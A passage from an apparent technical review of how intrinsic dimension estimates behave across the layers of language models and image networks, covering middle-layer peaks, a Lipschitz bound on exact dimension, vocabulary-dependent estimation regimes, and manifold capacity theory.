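Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak with how well the models predict text, measured by surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. Across the fifteen combinations of model and collection, models with an earlier peak tended to have lower surprisal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01). Models with a higher peak also tended to have lower surprisal, but this correlation (−0.46) was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). They suggest that a model that completes its analysis early has more layers left to refine its prediction.

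The evidence for this is thin. The start of the peak barely changes between collections, so the fifteen points are effectively five independent cases, and only OPT has a distinctly late peak. The models also differ in training data and design details. Delaying the peak in an otherwise unchanged model would be a better test.

### Peak or valley

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* reached a different conclusion in 2023. In transformers trained on protein sequences and on images, the estimated dimension rose in the first layers and then fell sharply. Towards the output it stayed roughly constant or formed a second, shallow peak. The most meaningful representations were at the end of the first peak, as in the dip of Image GPT, and the paper recommends choosing layers where the dimension is at a local minimum. Doimo and Laio worked on both this paper and the later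 one.

Some of the conflict may come from the data. Cheng and colleagues point out that the 2023 work on text was preliminary and covered one language model on one dataset. Their own results cover only text, so they don't contradict the findings for proteins and images. The two accounts also partly agree about the valley, because Cheng's probes and classifiers remain accurate after the peak. They disagree about whether the layers at the peak already encode meaning.

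The methods differ too. In 2023 the researchers averaged the representations of all tokens in a sequence, and tested for meaning by checking whether nearest neighbours belonged to the same category. Cheng and colleagues used the last token's representation and trained probes to test for meaning. They think these choices may explain part of the difference in results.

Suppose that one coordinate of a representation is 1 or −1 depending on the category, while fifty others vary randomly with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two points from different categories then includes 4 from the category coordinate and about 100 from the others. A point's nearest neighbours are therefore a poor guide to its category, but a trained probe can read the category from the one coordinate. If a later layer shrinks the other fifty, the dimension falls and nearest neighbours begin to share a category,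 although the layer has added no information about it. A trained probe would therefore detect the category at the peak, while a nearest-neighbour test would detect it only in the valley. Applying both tests to the same representations could settle whether this happens in real models.

### Brain recordings and sentence structure

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) compares models with human brains to investigate the peak's function. Three people listened to 20 hours of podcasts while a scanner recorded their brain activity. For every layer of three OPT models and Pythia-6.9B, the researchers fitted a linear map that predicts this activity from the model's representations. They measured dimension on different text, applying GRIDE to the representations of 20-word passages from the Pile.

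Layers with a higher estimated dimension predicted brain activity better, with average correlations between 0.85 and 0.96 in the four models. During Pythia's training, both the estimated dimension and the accuracy of predicting brain activity developed a peak at layer 13. In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 predicted brain activity best, and the model's next-token prediction began to improve quickly at the same layer. Cheng and Antonello take this as evidence that the model first builds a representation of the text and then predicts the next word.

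Other quantities that peak in the middle layers would also give high correlations, so these results don't show that dimension itself matters. The participation ratio, a measure of linear dimension, gave similar correlations in the OPT models but a correlation of −0.05 in Pythia. A profile of estimated dimension therefore can't replace one of linear dimension, even in the same model.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic measurement with TwoNN and 100-word passages from WikiText. It covered six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Gemma and Qwen models absent from the original study. Dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, and the probes for grammar and meaning again tended to do best there, though the results were noisy.

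They then compared pairs of sentence types that differ in complexity. One set used the same words except that four clauses were joined with either "and", which makes a flat list, or "that", which nests each clause inside the one before it. In five of the six models, the estimated dimensions of the two types diverged at or just before the layers where ordinary text peaks, and the nested sentences stayed higher in later layers. In Qwen they diverged much earlier. With only two clauses, the difference was slight or absent.

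Other forms of complexity raised the estimated dimension at different depths, so a higher estimate does not always point to the same stage of processing. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" interrupts its main clause, and people find it harder to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". Interrupted sentences had a higher estimated dimension, but mostly before the peak. After it, the difference vanished or, in four models, reversed. Sentences with an ambiguous relative clause had a slightly higher estimate than unambiguous ones at most depths.

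Baroni and colleagues also removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing layers in the peak changed the prediction for nested sentences especially often. In Qwen the sensitive layers came just after the peak, and in Gemma removing layers affected the flat sentences more. This experiment gives more direct evidence than a correlation does that the peak layers matter for nested structure. But removing a layer removes everything it does, so the experiment cannot show that these layers matter because of their high dimension.

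### Multiple-choice answers and reasoning traces

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) studied 28 models as they answered multiple-choice questions. They recorded the last-token representation, from which the model produces the letter of its answer. They took it from the residual stream, which Cheng and colleagues had also used, and from the output of each layer's feedforward part, which processes every position separately and adds its result to the stream. The feedforward outputs had a clear hump in estimated dimension, while the residual stream changed more smoothly and steadily, so the hump does not directly replicate the earlier peak.

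To find where in a model the answer forms, Joshi and colleagues converted each layer's representation into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. On many questions, accuracy rose most steeply after the peak in dimension. In Pythia models that did arithmetic, however, accuracy began to rise just after the estimated dimension of the residual stream reached a low point. They describe the link between dimension and decisions as correlational. They also found that last-layer dimension predicted accuracy only weakly, whereas the correlation is strong across image classifiers. Among all the language models that beat the baseline, the relation disappeared.

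Studies of reasoning traces, the step-by-step solutions that models write out, found no peak in dimension in the middle layers. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied solutions to school-level mathematics problems, mainly using Qwen3 models. Each step of writing a solution contributed one point per layer. The estimated dimension decreased in the middle layers.

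Zhang and colleagues nevertheless agree with Cheng and colleagues that the middle layers encode abstract structure. They gave a model sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. A probe trained on the patterns in one set of words recognised them in the other set best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify. This result matches their dimension result in depth, but they measured dimension on mathematics solutions rather than on these word patterns.

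In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) also followed representations step by step while models responded to prompts. The estimated dimension fell with depth, often to below ten. Models with a lower dimension did not reliably reason better.

### How far the estimates are comparable

The opposite shapes are less contradictory than they look, because the clouds consist of different things.

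| Study | What each point represents | Profile across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | the end of a 20-word passage | peak in the middle layers |
| Baroni and colleagues | the end of a 100-word passage | peak in the middle layers |
| Joshi and colleagues | the end of a multiple-choice question | hump in feedforward outputs, smoother change in the residual stream |
| Zhang and colleagues | one step of a written solution | fall in the middle layers |
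| Ma and colleagues | one step of a response | fall with depth |

Unrelated passages vary in topic, style and grammar, while the steps of one solution share a topic and most of their text. A point's nearest neighbours in a reasoning trace may therefore be the steps just before and after it. The estimators also assume that points are independent samples, but these steps depend on one another. A fall in the dimension of reasoning traces is therefore compatible with a peak for unrelated passages, even in the same model.

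The choice of texts also changes the height of a profile. In the experiments by Baroni and colleagues, longer inputs mostly had higher estimates, and the 100-word passages had the highest. Ma and colleagues started with one type of question from a standard test and added others until they had thirteen types, and the estimated dimension grew as the questions became more varied. A difference of five or ten between two studies may therefore come from their texts rather than their models.

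In all the studies, the estimated dimension is far below the number of coordinates. Joshi and colleagues mostly obtained values between 5 and 37 in models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, obtained estimates for six small models that were 1 to 3% of the number of coordinates. But this agreement is partly due to the method, because nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate high dimensions.

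The evidence for the peak itself is more consistent. The peak appeared with both GRIDE and TwoNN, in passages of 20 to 100 words and in several families of models. But most of the evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers, and Baroni and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models with more than 14 billion parameters.

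## Two tests of what the dimension estimates measure

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on the idea, common among researchers, that a rise in estimated dimension shows a network adding something to its representations, such as new features or a more abstract description of the input. Schulte and Rügamer prove that exact dimension can't rise across the layers of most networks, so rising estimates must reflect something else. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco find that the estimates for language models depend heavily on how many different words the sampled texts end with.

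### A Lipschitz layer cannot raise exact dimension

The proof compares small balls before and after a layer. Let f be a layer that stretches distances by at most a factor of L. Let x be an input and y = f(x) its output, and let μ and ν be the distributions of the inputs and outputs, respectively.

1. Every input within distance ρ of x lands within distance Lρ of y.
2. The output ball of radius Lρ therefore holds at least as much probability as the input ball of radius ρ, so ν(B(y, Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)).
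3. Take logarithms and divide both sides by log(Lρ). This number is negative once Lρ is below 1, so the inequality reverses:

   log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log L + log ρ).

4. Let ρ shrink to zero. Then log ρ goes to minus infinity while log L stays fixed and stops mattering. The left side tends to the exact dimension at y, and the right side to the exact dimension at x.

The exact dimension at y is therefore at most the exact dimension at x. A large L can spread the outputs much further apart than the inputs, but in the limit the dimension depends only on the exponent of the radius, which L doesn't change. The same argument applies to each layer in turn, so exact dimension can't rise as data passes through a network.

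The result also holds if each category of image lies on its own manifold, because the exact dimension at a point depends only on the region immediately around it. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of individual ImageNet categories in ResNet-34 and other convolutional networks, and these estimates rose too.

### Which networks and measurements the theorem covers

Linear and convolutional layers with finite weights are Lipschitz, as are ReLUs, pooling, normalisation and the step that adds a layer's output to its input. Schulte and Rügamer list exceptions, including operations that jump, such as coarse rounding or a switch that passes an input only to the highest-scoring components. Self-attention, the step in which a transformer passes information between positions, is another exception. It multiplies its inputs by weights that depend on those same inputs, so its slope grows with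 their size and has no fixed upper limit. The slope is limited on any bounded set of inputs, so Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to such sets for self-attention.

These exceptions barely weaken the result, because the proof needs the layer to be Lipschitz only in some small neighbourhood of x. Self-attention meets that condition everywhere, and a rounding step meets it everywhere except at its jumps.

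Transformers raise a more serious difficulty, because the theorem is about the whole output of a layer, while many studies of transformers measure the representation at a single position. No theorem about whole layers rules out a rise in dimension at one position. Suppose a sequence has two positions, the first holding a random number u and the second always holding 0. The pair (u, 0) has dimension 1. If self-attention adds the first position to the second, the pair becomes (u, u), which still has dimension 1, but the dimension of the second position alone rises from 0 to 1.

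In vision transformers, Schulte and Rügamer measured an extra position that the model uses to collect information about the whole image. Its value at the input is the same for every image, so its exact dimension starts at zero and can only stay there or rise. The estimates therefore strictly contradict the theorem for convolutional networks, where the measurements cover whole layers, but not for transformers measured at one position.

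### An error that changes from layer to layer

The theorem rules out a rise in exact dimension for convolutional networks, so the measured rise must come from errors that vary between layers. A higher estimate therefore doesn't always mean a higher exact dimension, even if all the estimates are too low. This contradicts a common defence of these estimators, which is that comparisons between layers are valid because the estimates all err in the same direction. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimated profiles are "not at all indicative" of the exact dimensions.

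The shortfall can also be very large, and none of the values of k that Schulte and Rügamer tried removed it. In high dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away, so an estimator that assumes small neighbourhoods has none to use. With 5,000 points in a ball of radius 1, one has to go about 0.014 from the centre to expect one point in two dimensions, and 0.84 in fifty.

The rise remains after correcting for this shortfall. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, simulated balls of every dimension up to 400 to find the one that best matched the data. They compared the ratios of neighbour distances and the angles between the directions to a point's neighbours. The simulated samples were as large as the real ones, so they had a similar shortfall, which largely cancels in the comparison. In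 four convolutional networks, the calibrated estimate rose and fell much as the TwoNN estimate did.

The height of the peak, however, depended on how the dimension was estimated. Huang and colleagues tried two versions of the estimate, one that matched both the average and the spread of the angles, and one that matched only the spread. At the layer where the spread-only version peaked, the other version gave estimates that were 100 to 214 dimensions lower. The researchers trace such gaps to differences in the length of the representations. In a synthetic cloud of dimension 70 whose points varied greatly in length, the version that matched both gave about 23 and the spread-only version gave about 67. After they removed the differences in length, the version that matched both gave about 72.

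### Text has exact dimension zero

There is a simpler reason the estimates can't be exact dimensions for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows a finite number of 20-token texts, about 10^94, and a model with fixed weights maps each text to exactly one point per layer. If a text has positive probability c, every ball around its point has probability at least c, so the exact dimension there is zero, as it was at the origin in the circle example.

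Schulte and Rügamer prove that the exact dimension is zero at every layer for texts of any finite length, because all such texts can be put in a list. The exact dimension therefore can't explain why the estimates change from layer to layer. An estimate of 20 or 50 for a language model can only describe how the points are arranged at the scale of the distances between them.

Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this result to images. Although there are also only finitely many possible digital images, they regard pixel values as rounded measurements of light, which varies continuously, whereas no continuous range lies between two words. Whether images have a positive exact dimension therefore depends on whether we treat the data as the stored files or the scenes they record.

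### Neighbour distances in three language models

To find out what drives the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer passed 10,000 prompts from WikiText through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They applied GRIDE to the last-token representations at six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. In all three models the estimates rose, especially in the early layers.

The distances between neighbours grew from layer to layer. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th, so the ratios between them shrank towards one. GRIDE gives a higher dimension estimate when these ratios are closer to one. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

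Suppose the 32nd neighbour is typically at distance 10 and the 64th at 11. The ratio is 1.1, which implies a dimension of about 7. If a layer adds 10 to both distances, they become 20 and 21, and the ratio of 1.05 implies a dimension of about 14. If the layer instead doubles both distances, they become 20 and 22, so the ratio stays the same and expanding the whole cloud evenly doesn't change the estimate. To raise the estimate, a layer has to add about as much distance between close points as between distant ones.

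Schulte and Rügamer considered several possible causes of the growing distances:

- *Ambient dimension.* It is the same at every layer of these models. In the convolutional networks it does change, but its profile doesn't resemble that of the estimates.
- *Cosine similarity*, which measures whether two representations point in similar directions. It averaged around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia, and barely changed with depth.
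- *Length.* The distance of the representations from the origin grew together with the neighbour distances.

They favour the explanation that distances grow because the representations get longer. They suggest that a language model adds the context of each text to its last-token representation, which moves different texts into different regions. This is plausible for language models, but length alone can't raise the dimension estimates, for the same reason that doubling all distances can't. The explanation also doesn't carry over to the convolutional networks, where the representations tended to become shorter with depth but the estimates still rose in the early layers.

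### The spread of variance across linear directions

What matters more is how the variance is distributed. Schulte and Rügamer measured this with the von Neumann entropy of the eigenvalues. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variance along the principal components, the entropy is

S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

When D components have equal shares and the others have none, S is log D, so e^S is a soft count of directions, much like the participation ratio. For the saddle rim, whose eigenvalues are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, e^S is about 2.4.

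In the three language models, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell later, as did the estimated dimension. The two profiles were also similar in the convolutional networks and vision transformers. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the exact dimension, but it can raise the entropy by stretching directions that had little variance. Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose that the estimates reflect how widely the variance is spread across linear directions.

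The evidence for this is the resemblance between two curves, but other evidence suggests that the eigenvalues can't be the whole explanation. Ansuini and colleagues compared VGG-16's last hidden layer with a random Gaussian cloud that had the same eigenvalues, and therefore the same entropy. The cloud's TwoNN estimate was far higher, so entropy does not determine the estimate. A dense sample of the saddle rim shows the same thing, with an estimate near 1 where e^S is 2.4.

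Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, compared TwoNN with linear dimension in Llama, Mistral and seven sizes of Pythia. The number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance grew in proportion to model width, while the TwoNN estimate stayed around ten. Shuffling the words in each sentence lowered the TwoNN estimate and raised the linear dimension, so the two kinds of dimension can move in opposite directions. This doesn't directly refute Schulte and Rügamer, because the 99% rule counts many directions with little variance, to which entropy gives little weight. A layer that spreads the variance more evenly will often raise the TwoNN estimate, but curvature and clusters can change the estimate independently of that spread.

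### A strip that becomes a square

The best reply to the theorem is that dimension is estimated from the distances between sampled points, which are not infinitely small. A layer can make a previously undetectable direction detectable at that scale by stretching the data along it.

If 100 points are spread at random over a strip of length 1 and width 0.001, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away, five times the width of the strip. A neighbour 0.005 away along the strip and 0.0005 across it is at a total distance of 0.00502. The width hardly affects the distance, so TwoNN returns a dimension of about 1.

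If a layer then stretches the short side 1,000 times, the strip becomes a square with sides of length 1. The nearest neighbours are now about 0.05 away and can lie in any direction, so TwoNN returns about 2. The exact dimension was already 2 before the stretch, because even a very thin strip is a piece of the plane. With 25,000 points, neighbours in the original strip would have been about 0.0001 apart, a tenth of its width, and the estimate would have been close to 2 before the stretch as well. The soft count e^S also rises from almost exactly 1 to 2, so in this example the finite-scale reply and the entropy explanation describe the same change.

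The theorem barely limits the quotient at practical scales. Suppose L is 1,000 and an input ball of radius ρ holds probability ρ². The inequality in step 3 then allows the quotient at the output to be as high as 4 at a radius of 0.001. The limit falls to 2.2 only at a radius of 10^−27.

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) had made a similar point three years earlier in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. They noted that dimension cannot rise with depth for smooth continuous manifolds, but suggested that the estimate can. If one coordinate of a manifold is multiplied by a large factor, the manifold looks one-dimensional. When a network shrinks this coordinate back, the estimate rises but the true dimension doesn't change. The random brightness that Ansuini and colleagues added to handwritten digits is a coordinate of this kind.

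Cagnetta and colleagues generated their own data with the Random Hierarchy Model, a synthetic classification task. Random rules turn each category into a group of features and each feature into a group of smaller ones, and several equivalent groups can stand for the same feature. They trained a convolutional network on this task and estimated dimension from how quickly the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the sample grows. The estimate fell with depth and never rose. They say it fell because the network learned to give equivalent groups the same representation, and didn't rise because no irrelevant directions dominated the distances.

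### What remains of the earlier claims

The theorem shows that the early layers of a convolutional classifier cannot give the data more degrees of freedom. It also makes the heights of the peaks hard to interpret. If an estimate near 100 in the middle of a VGG network were a lower bound on the exact dimension there, the input images would also need an exact dimension of at least 100, and the smaller estimates at the input would be far too low. But the estimate may not be a lower bound, because noise at short distances pushes estimates up towards the ambient dimension, as Huang and colleagues point out.

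The theorem allows the fall in later layers but doesn't confirm it. A layer can shrink a direction until it no longer affects the distances between neighbours, while keeping all the information along that direction. A low estimate near the output is therefore poor evidence that the network has discarded information.

Many other findings still hold because they don't require the estimates to equal the exact dimension. Training changes the profile of VGG-16, and shuffled labels prevent the late fall. Networks with lower estimates in their last hidden layer tend to make fewer errors, though the earlier doubts about causation remain. In language models, probes for grammar and meaning approach their best accuracy around the peak. These findings concern the arrangement of neighbours at a particular sample size and scale, so studies need to report both, and estimates from different scales aren't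 interchangeable.

Schulte and Rügamer propose a minimum requirement for future estimators: the estimates should never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. The requirement is hard to meet, as the strip illustrates, because a hundred points on the strip look much like a hundred points on a line with slight jitter. An estimator would return 2 for the strip only if it were designed to treat the jitter as part of the data.

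### Eleven datasets with different numbers of nouns

The second test varies the texts instead of the estimator. Osman and colleagues took passages of four consecutive sentences from Wikipedia articles and cut each one off after a chosen noun in the fourth sentence. They recorded the representation at that noun, which was the last word the model processed.

They built eleven datasets of N = 10,000 passages each. In the first, every passage ended with the same noun. The others used 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 different final nouns, with the same number of passages for each noun. The preceding sentences varied in all the datasets, so the experiment isolates the effect of variety in the last word. They ran it mainly on Qwen3-8B and repeated it on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four sizes of Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

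They used GRIDE at six scales. In their notation k is the rank of the farther neighbour, so at a scale of 128 GRIDE compares the 64th neighbour with the 128th. The k of 32 that Cheng and colleagues used most often corresponds to 64 in this notation. At each scale the datasets fell into two groups. Datasets with few nouns had low estimates, which fell further as nouns were added. Datasets with many nouns had high estimates, which rose as nouns were added and then levelled off.

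Osman and colleagues explain this by counting. Suppose that passages ending with the same noun form a tight cluster. With n nouns, each cluster has m = N/n passages. At k = 128 there are three possibilities:

| Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 or more | same noun | same noun | how one word varies with its context |
| 65 to 128 | same noun | different noun | a mixture |
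| 64 or fewer | different noun | different noun | how different words are spread out |

The change begins when m equals k, or equivalently when the number of different nouns is N/k, which is 625 at k = 16 and about 20 at k = 512. Osman and colleagues call the two sides of this change the local and global regimes. They tested the formula by plotting the estimates against k/m. The curves for all six scales fell onto a single line, which rose through the predicted point without any fitted parameters. The change occurred where predicted in all eight models. It also appeared with the k-neighbour maximum-likelihood estimator and with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names.

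The clustering assumption holds well except near the output. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, nearly all of a passage's m − 1 nearest neighbours ended with the same noun. In the last layers of the most varied datasets, this share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, still far above the chance level of 1/n.

The reasons for the two trends are less certain. Osman and colleagues suggest that in the global regime, more nouns cover more independent directions, and that in the local regime, more passages per noun give a fuller picture of how the noun's representation varies. An edge effect could also contribute to the local trend. When k is close to m, the neighbourhood includes almost the whole cluster, and nearest-neighbour estimators return low values when their neighbourhoods reach the edge of the data.

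The peak in the middle layers passes this test. It appears in both regimes, for passages that share a last word and for passages that don't. Two of the three researchers, Baroni and Macocco, had also worked on the study that reported this peak. A second, sharper peak appears in the last layers, but only in the dataset at the transition. Osman and colleagues attribute it to the clusters loosening, which moves the estimate from the local regime to the global one. The same artefact could have contributed to the second peak that Cheng and colleagues had found near the output in all five of their models, because ordinary text contains words of every frequency, some of them near the transition at any scale.

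### Nouns and prepositions

The dimension estimates can be misleading when used to compare word classes. Osman and colleagues first took 10,000 passages ending with nouns and 10,000 ending with prepositions, without controlling the number of different words. At k = 128, nouns had a much higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B, which could be mistaken for evidence that nouns have richer meanings.

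But the noun passages contained more than 2,600 different nouns, with fewer than four passages per noun on average, while the preposition passages contained about 43 prepositions, with about 230 passages each. The noun estimate therefore mostly described how different nouns are spread out, and the preposition estimate mostly described how each preposition varies with context. When the researchers used 25 words from each class, with 400 passages per word, both estimates were in the local regime, and prepositions now had the higher dimension.

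Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The matched comparison indicates that the representation of a typical preposition varies with context in more directions than that of a typical noun. It doesn't show that prepositions as a class are more complex, and a comparison in the global regime is difficult because English has so few prepositions.

The same problem can affect comparisons that use multiple-choice prompts, which often end with a fixed phrase such as "Answer:". If every prompt in a dataset ends with the same phrase, the prompts share a last token, so every estimate is local and can't be compared with estimates for unrelated passages. Baroni and colleagues' comparison of sentences joined with "and" or "that" is safer, because the two versions otherwise contain the same words.

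### Word variety and the shuffled-text control

The main evidence that the peak depends on meaningful text is the control by Cheng and colleagues, in which the estimates for shuffled text stayed low. Both the original and the shuffled sequences ended at arbitrary points, so their last tokens should have about the same frequencies as tokens in the whole collection. The number of different last tokens and the number of sequences per token should then be nearly the same for both, so a difference in the variety of last tokens can't explain the low estimates.

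However, the regime also depends on how tightly sequences with the same last token cluster, and shuffling could change that. A token that makes up 5% of a collection, as a comma might, ends about 500 of 10,000 sequences, far more than the 64 neighbours that Cheng and colleagues usually needed. If a meaningless context has little influence on the last-token representation, these 500 sequences will lie closer together in shuffled text than in ordinary text. More neighbourhoods in shuffled text would then contain only sequences with the same last token, and the estimate would be local more often. The loss of meaning would still cause the low estimates, but partly by changing the regime. Measuring the share of neighbours with the same last token in both versions would show how large this effect is.

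Word variety itself could more easily affect the results of the shuffling experiment by Lee and colleagues. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed pattern that always ends with one of 50 job nouns, so 10,000 sentences contain about 200 for each noun. They then shuffled the words within each sentence. A shuffled sentence can end with any of its words, which come from a vocabulary of about 600, so most last words have fewer than 20 sentences each. TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours, so the estimates for both the original and shuffled sentences are probably in the local regime, where Osman and colleagues found lower estimates for larger vocabularies. Word variety would then lower the estimate for the shuffled sentences even if meaning had no effect. This is a prediction, because Osman and colleagues didn't test scales below k = 16.

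*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) permutes the 1,024 tokens of a single text and uses every token as a point, so the ordered and shuffled clouds come from exactly the same tokens. But such a cloud describes the arrangement of tokens within one text, so it can't show why the estimates for thousands of separate texts fall when the words are out of order. To investigate that, one could shuffle every word except the last in each text.

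## Class manifolds: measuring how separable categories become

Neighbour-based estimates describe the shape of a cloud of representations, but they don't show whether that shape suits the network's task. *Manifold capacity* relates shape to one simple task, separating categories with a flat boundary. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) developed the theory in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* to explain how a brain could recognise an object in any position or lighting. It applies equally to the layers of an artificial network.

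The theory's basic object is the *class manifold*, the set of one layer's representations of all inputs in a category. Despite its name, a class manifold doesn't have to be smooth. In experiments it is a cloud of points, for example one for each image of a dog.

### Capacity and its two limits

Suppose a layer has N units and represents P categories, each labeled +1 or −1 at random with equal probability. A flat boundary through the origin separates the labels if every point of the +1 categories lies on one side and every point of the −1 categories lies on the other. When P and N are large, whether such a boundary exists depends almost entirely on the ratio P/N. As P/N rises past a critical value, called the manifold capacity, the fraction of random labelings with such a boundary falls from nearly all to almost none.

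Capacity is highest when every category is a single point. Cover's counting theorem, from 1965, gives the number of separable splits of P points with no special alignment as

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 2^P splits in total. Four points in a layer of two units have 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable splits out of 16, and the share is always exactly half when P is 2N. In larger layers the share falls more abruptly around that value. With 100 units, nearly all splits of 150 points are separable, but fewer than one in a thousand splits of 250 points. The capacity of single points is therefore 2.

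Capacity is lowest when every category fills an unbounded flat set of dimension D, such as an endless line or plane. A boundary can keep such a set on one side only by running parallel to it. Each category removes D of the N directions in which the boundary could tilt, so P categories leave N − PD. Along the remaining directions, every set reduces to a single point, so P can be at most 2(N − PD). Solving for P/N gives a capacity of 2/(1 + 2D).

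With 1,000 units, a boundary can split 2,000 single points but only about 95 flat sets of dimension 10. Real class manifolds are bounded, so their capacity lies between these limits. Capacity also depends on how many points are sampled from each category. If each category consists of M unrelated points, the boundary must classify all P × M points correctly, and capacity is only 2/M. A measured capacity is therefore hard to interpret without the number of images per category.

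Researchers measure capacity by removing dimensions from the representations, because they can't keep adding categories to a trained network until the splits fail. They project the representations onto n random directions, draw random splits, and find the n at which half of the splits are separable. Capacity is the number of categories, P, divided by that n. If 50 categories reach this point at n = 400, capacity is 0.125.

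### Anchor points, radius and dimension

Many boundaries may separate the same split. The one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest point, is perpendicular to a vector

w = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_P y_P x_P.

Here each y is a category's label, each λ is zero or positive, and each x is a single point that represents the whole category, which Chung and colleagues call its *anchor point*. The anchor point is either a point on the class manifold or a weighted average of several such points. Replacing every category with its anchor point would not move the boundary.

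A category's anchor point depends on the other categories. One part of the dog manifold may come up against the boundary when dogs have to be separated from wolves, and another part when they have to be separated from cars. Varying the labels and positions of the other categories therefore produces a whole distribution of anchor points. Let s be the anchor point's offset from the category's centre, measured in units of the centre's distance from the origin. Let t be a list of independent, normally distributed numbers, which stands for the influence of all the other categories. *Manifold radius* R and *manifold dimension* D are then

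R² = average of |s|², D = average of (t · s/|s|)².

For a ball, s always lies along the same line as t, so the second average is the mean of |t|², which equals the ball's ordinary dimension.

For other shapes, manifold dimension counts only the directions that affect where the boundary can go. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When the ellipsoid is small compared with its distance from the origin, its manifold dimension is about 14, because the long axes largely determine where it meets the boundary. As the ellipsoid grows without changing shape, the dimension rises towards 200, because even the short axes become long enough to restrict where the boundary can go.

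A TwoNN estimate measures something different from manifold dimension. For a densely sampled curve, such as the saddle rim, the estimate is about 1, but the manifold dimension can be much higher because a flat boundary must keep the whole curve, including all its bends, on one side.

Once the manifold dimension is above about 5, capacity is close to that of balls with the same radius and dimension. If R√D is also well above 1, capacity is roughly

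(1 + 1/R²) / D.

Capacity therefore rises when class manifolds become smaller or vary in fewer relevant directions. High-dimensional manifolds must be small to remain separable. At a dimension of 100, substantial capacity requires a radius of around 0.1.

Capacity also depends on the positions of the centres. The original theory places class manifolds at random, but in a real network related categories, such as breeds of dog, may have centres in similar directions. A random split then has to divide categories that lie close together, which lowers capacity.

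### Capacity in trained image networks

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, applied the theory to AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets trained on ImageNet. They used 50 categories at a time and recorded 4,096 randomly chosen units at each layer. For some tests they used all roughly 1,000 images in a category, and for others only the tenth that AlexNet classified most confidently. They also made smooth manifolds by gradually shifting or slanting a single image. To handle correlated manifold centres, they removed the directions that the centres share before applying the theory.

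Real categories were hardly more separable than random groups of images in the pixels, but in the last layers their capacity was about ten times that of random groups. Most of the increase came late in the network. For the smooth manifolds with the largest distortions, capacity grew almost a hundredfold between the pixels and the last layer.

For the confidently classified images in AlexNet, manifold dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20, and manifold radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. By the rough formula, these changes raise capacity from about 0.02 to 0.13. The fall in dimension alone would multiply capacity by 4, and the fall in radius alone by about 1.7. Cohen and colleagues also found that dimension contributed more when they replaced the class manifolds with balls. Balls with each layer's measured dimension but the radius from the pixels had 90% of the full capacity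 in early layers and 55% in the last ones. Balls with the measured radius but the dimension from the pixels showed only a small improvement.

Manifold dimension rose in some intermediate layers rather than falling steadily, much as the neighbour-based estimates do. ReLUs tended to increase dimension while reducing the radius and the correlation between centres. Pooling reduced dimension and radius but usually increased the correlation. In the trained networks, a convolution, a ReLU and a pooling step together tended to reduce all three.

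Capacity improved very little in the same architecture with random weights, and the correlation between centres did not fall as it did after training, so training accounts for most of the effect. Cohen and colleagues selected images by AlexNet's own confidence, which could have favoured its late layers, but the improvement relative to random groups was even larger when they used every image.

They also changed the representations directly. Enlarging the class manifolds around their centres lowered capacity, and moving the centres to random positions raised it, especially in early layers. These manipulations confirm that size and position affect linear separability. Capacity describes only the images in the sample, so the results don't show how well the network would classify new ones.

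### Memorised labels and the resetting of single layers

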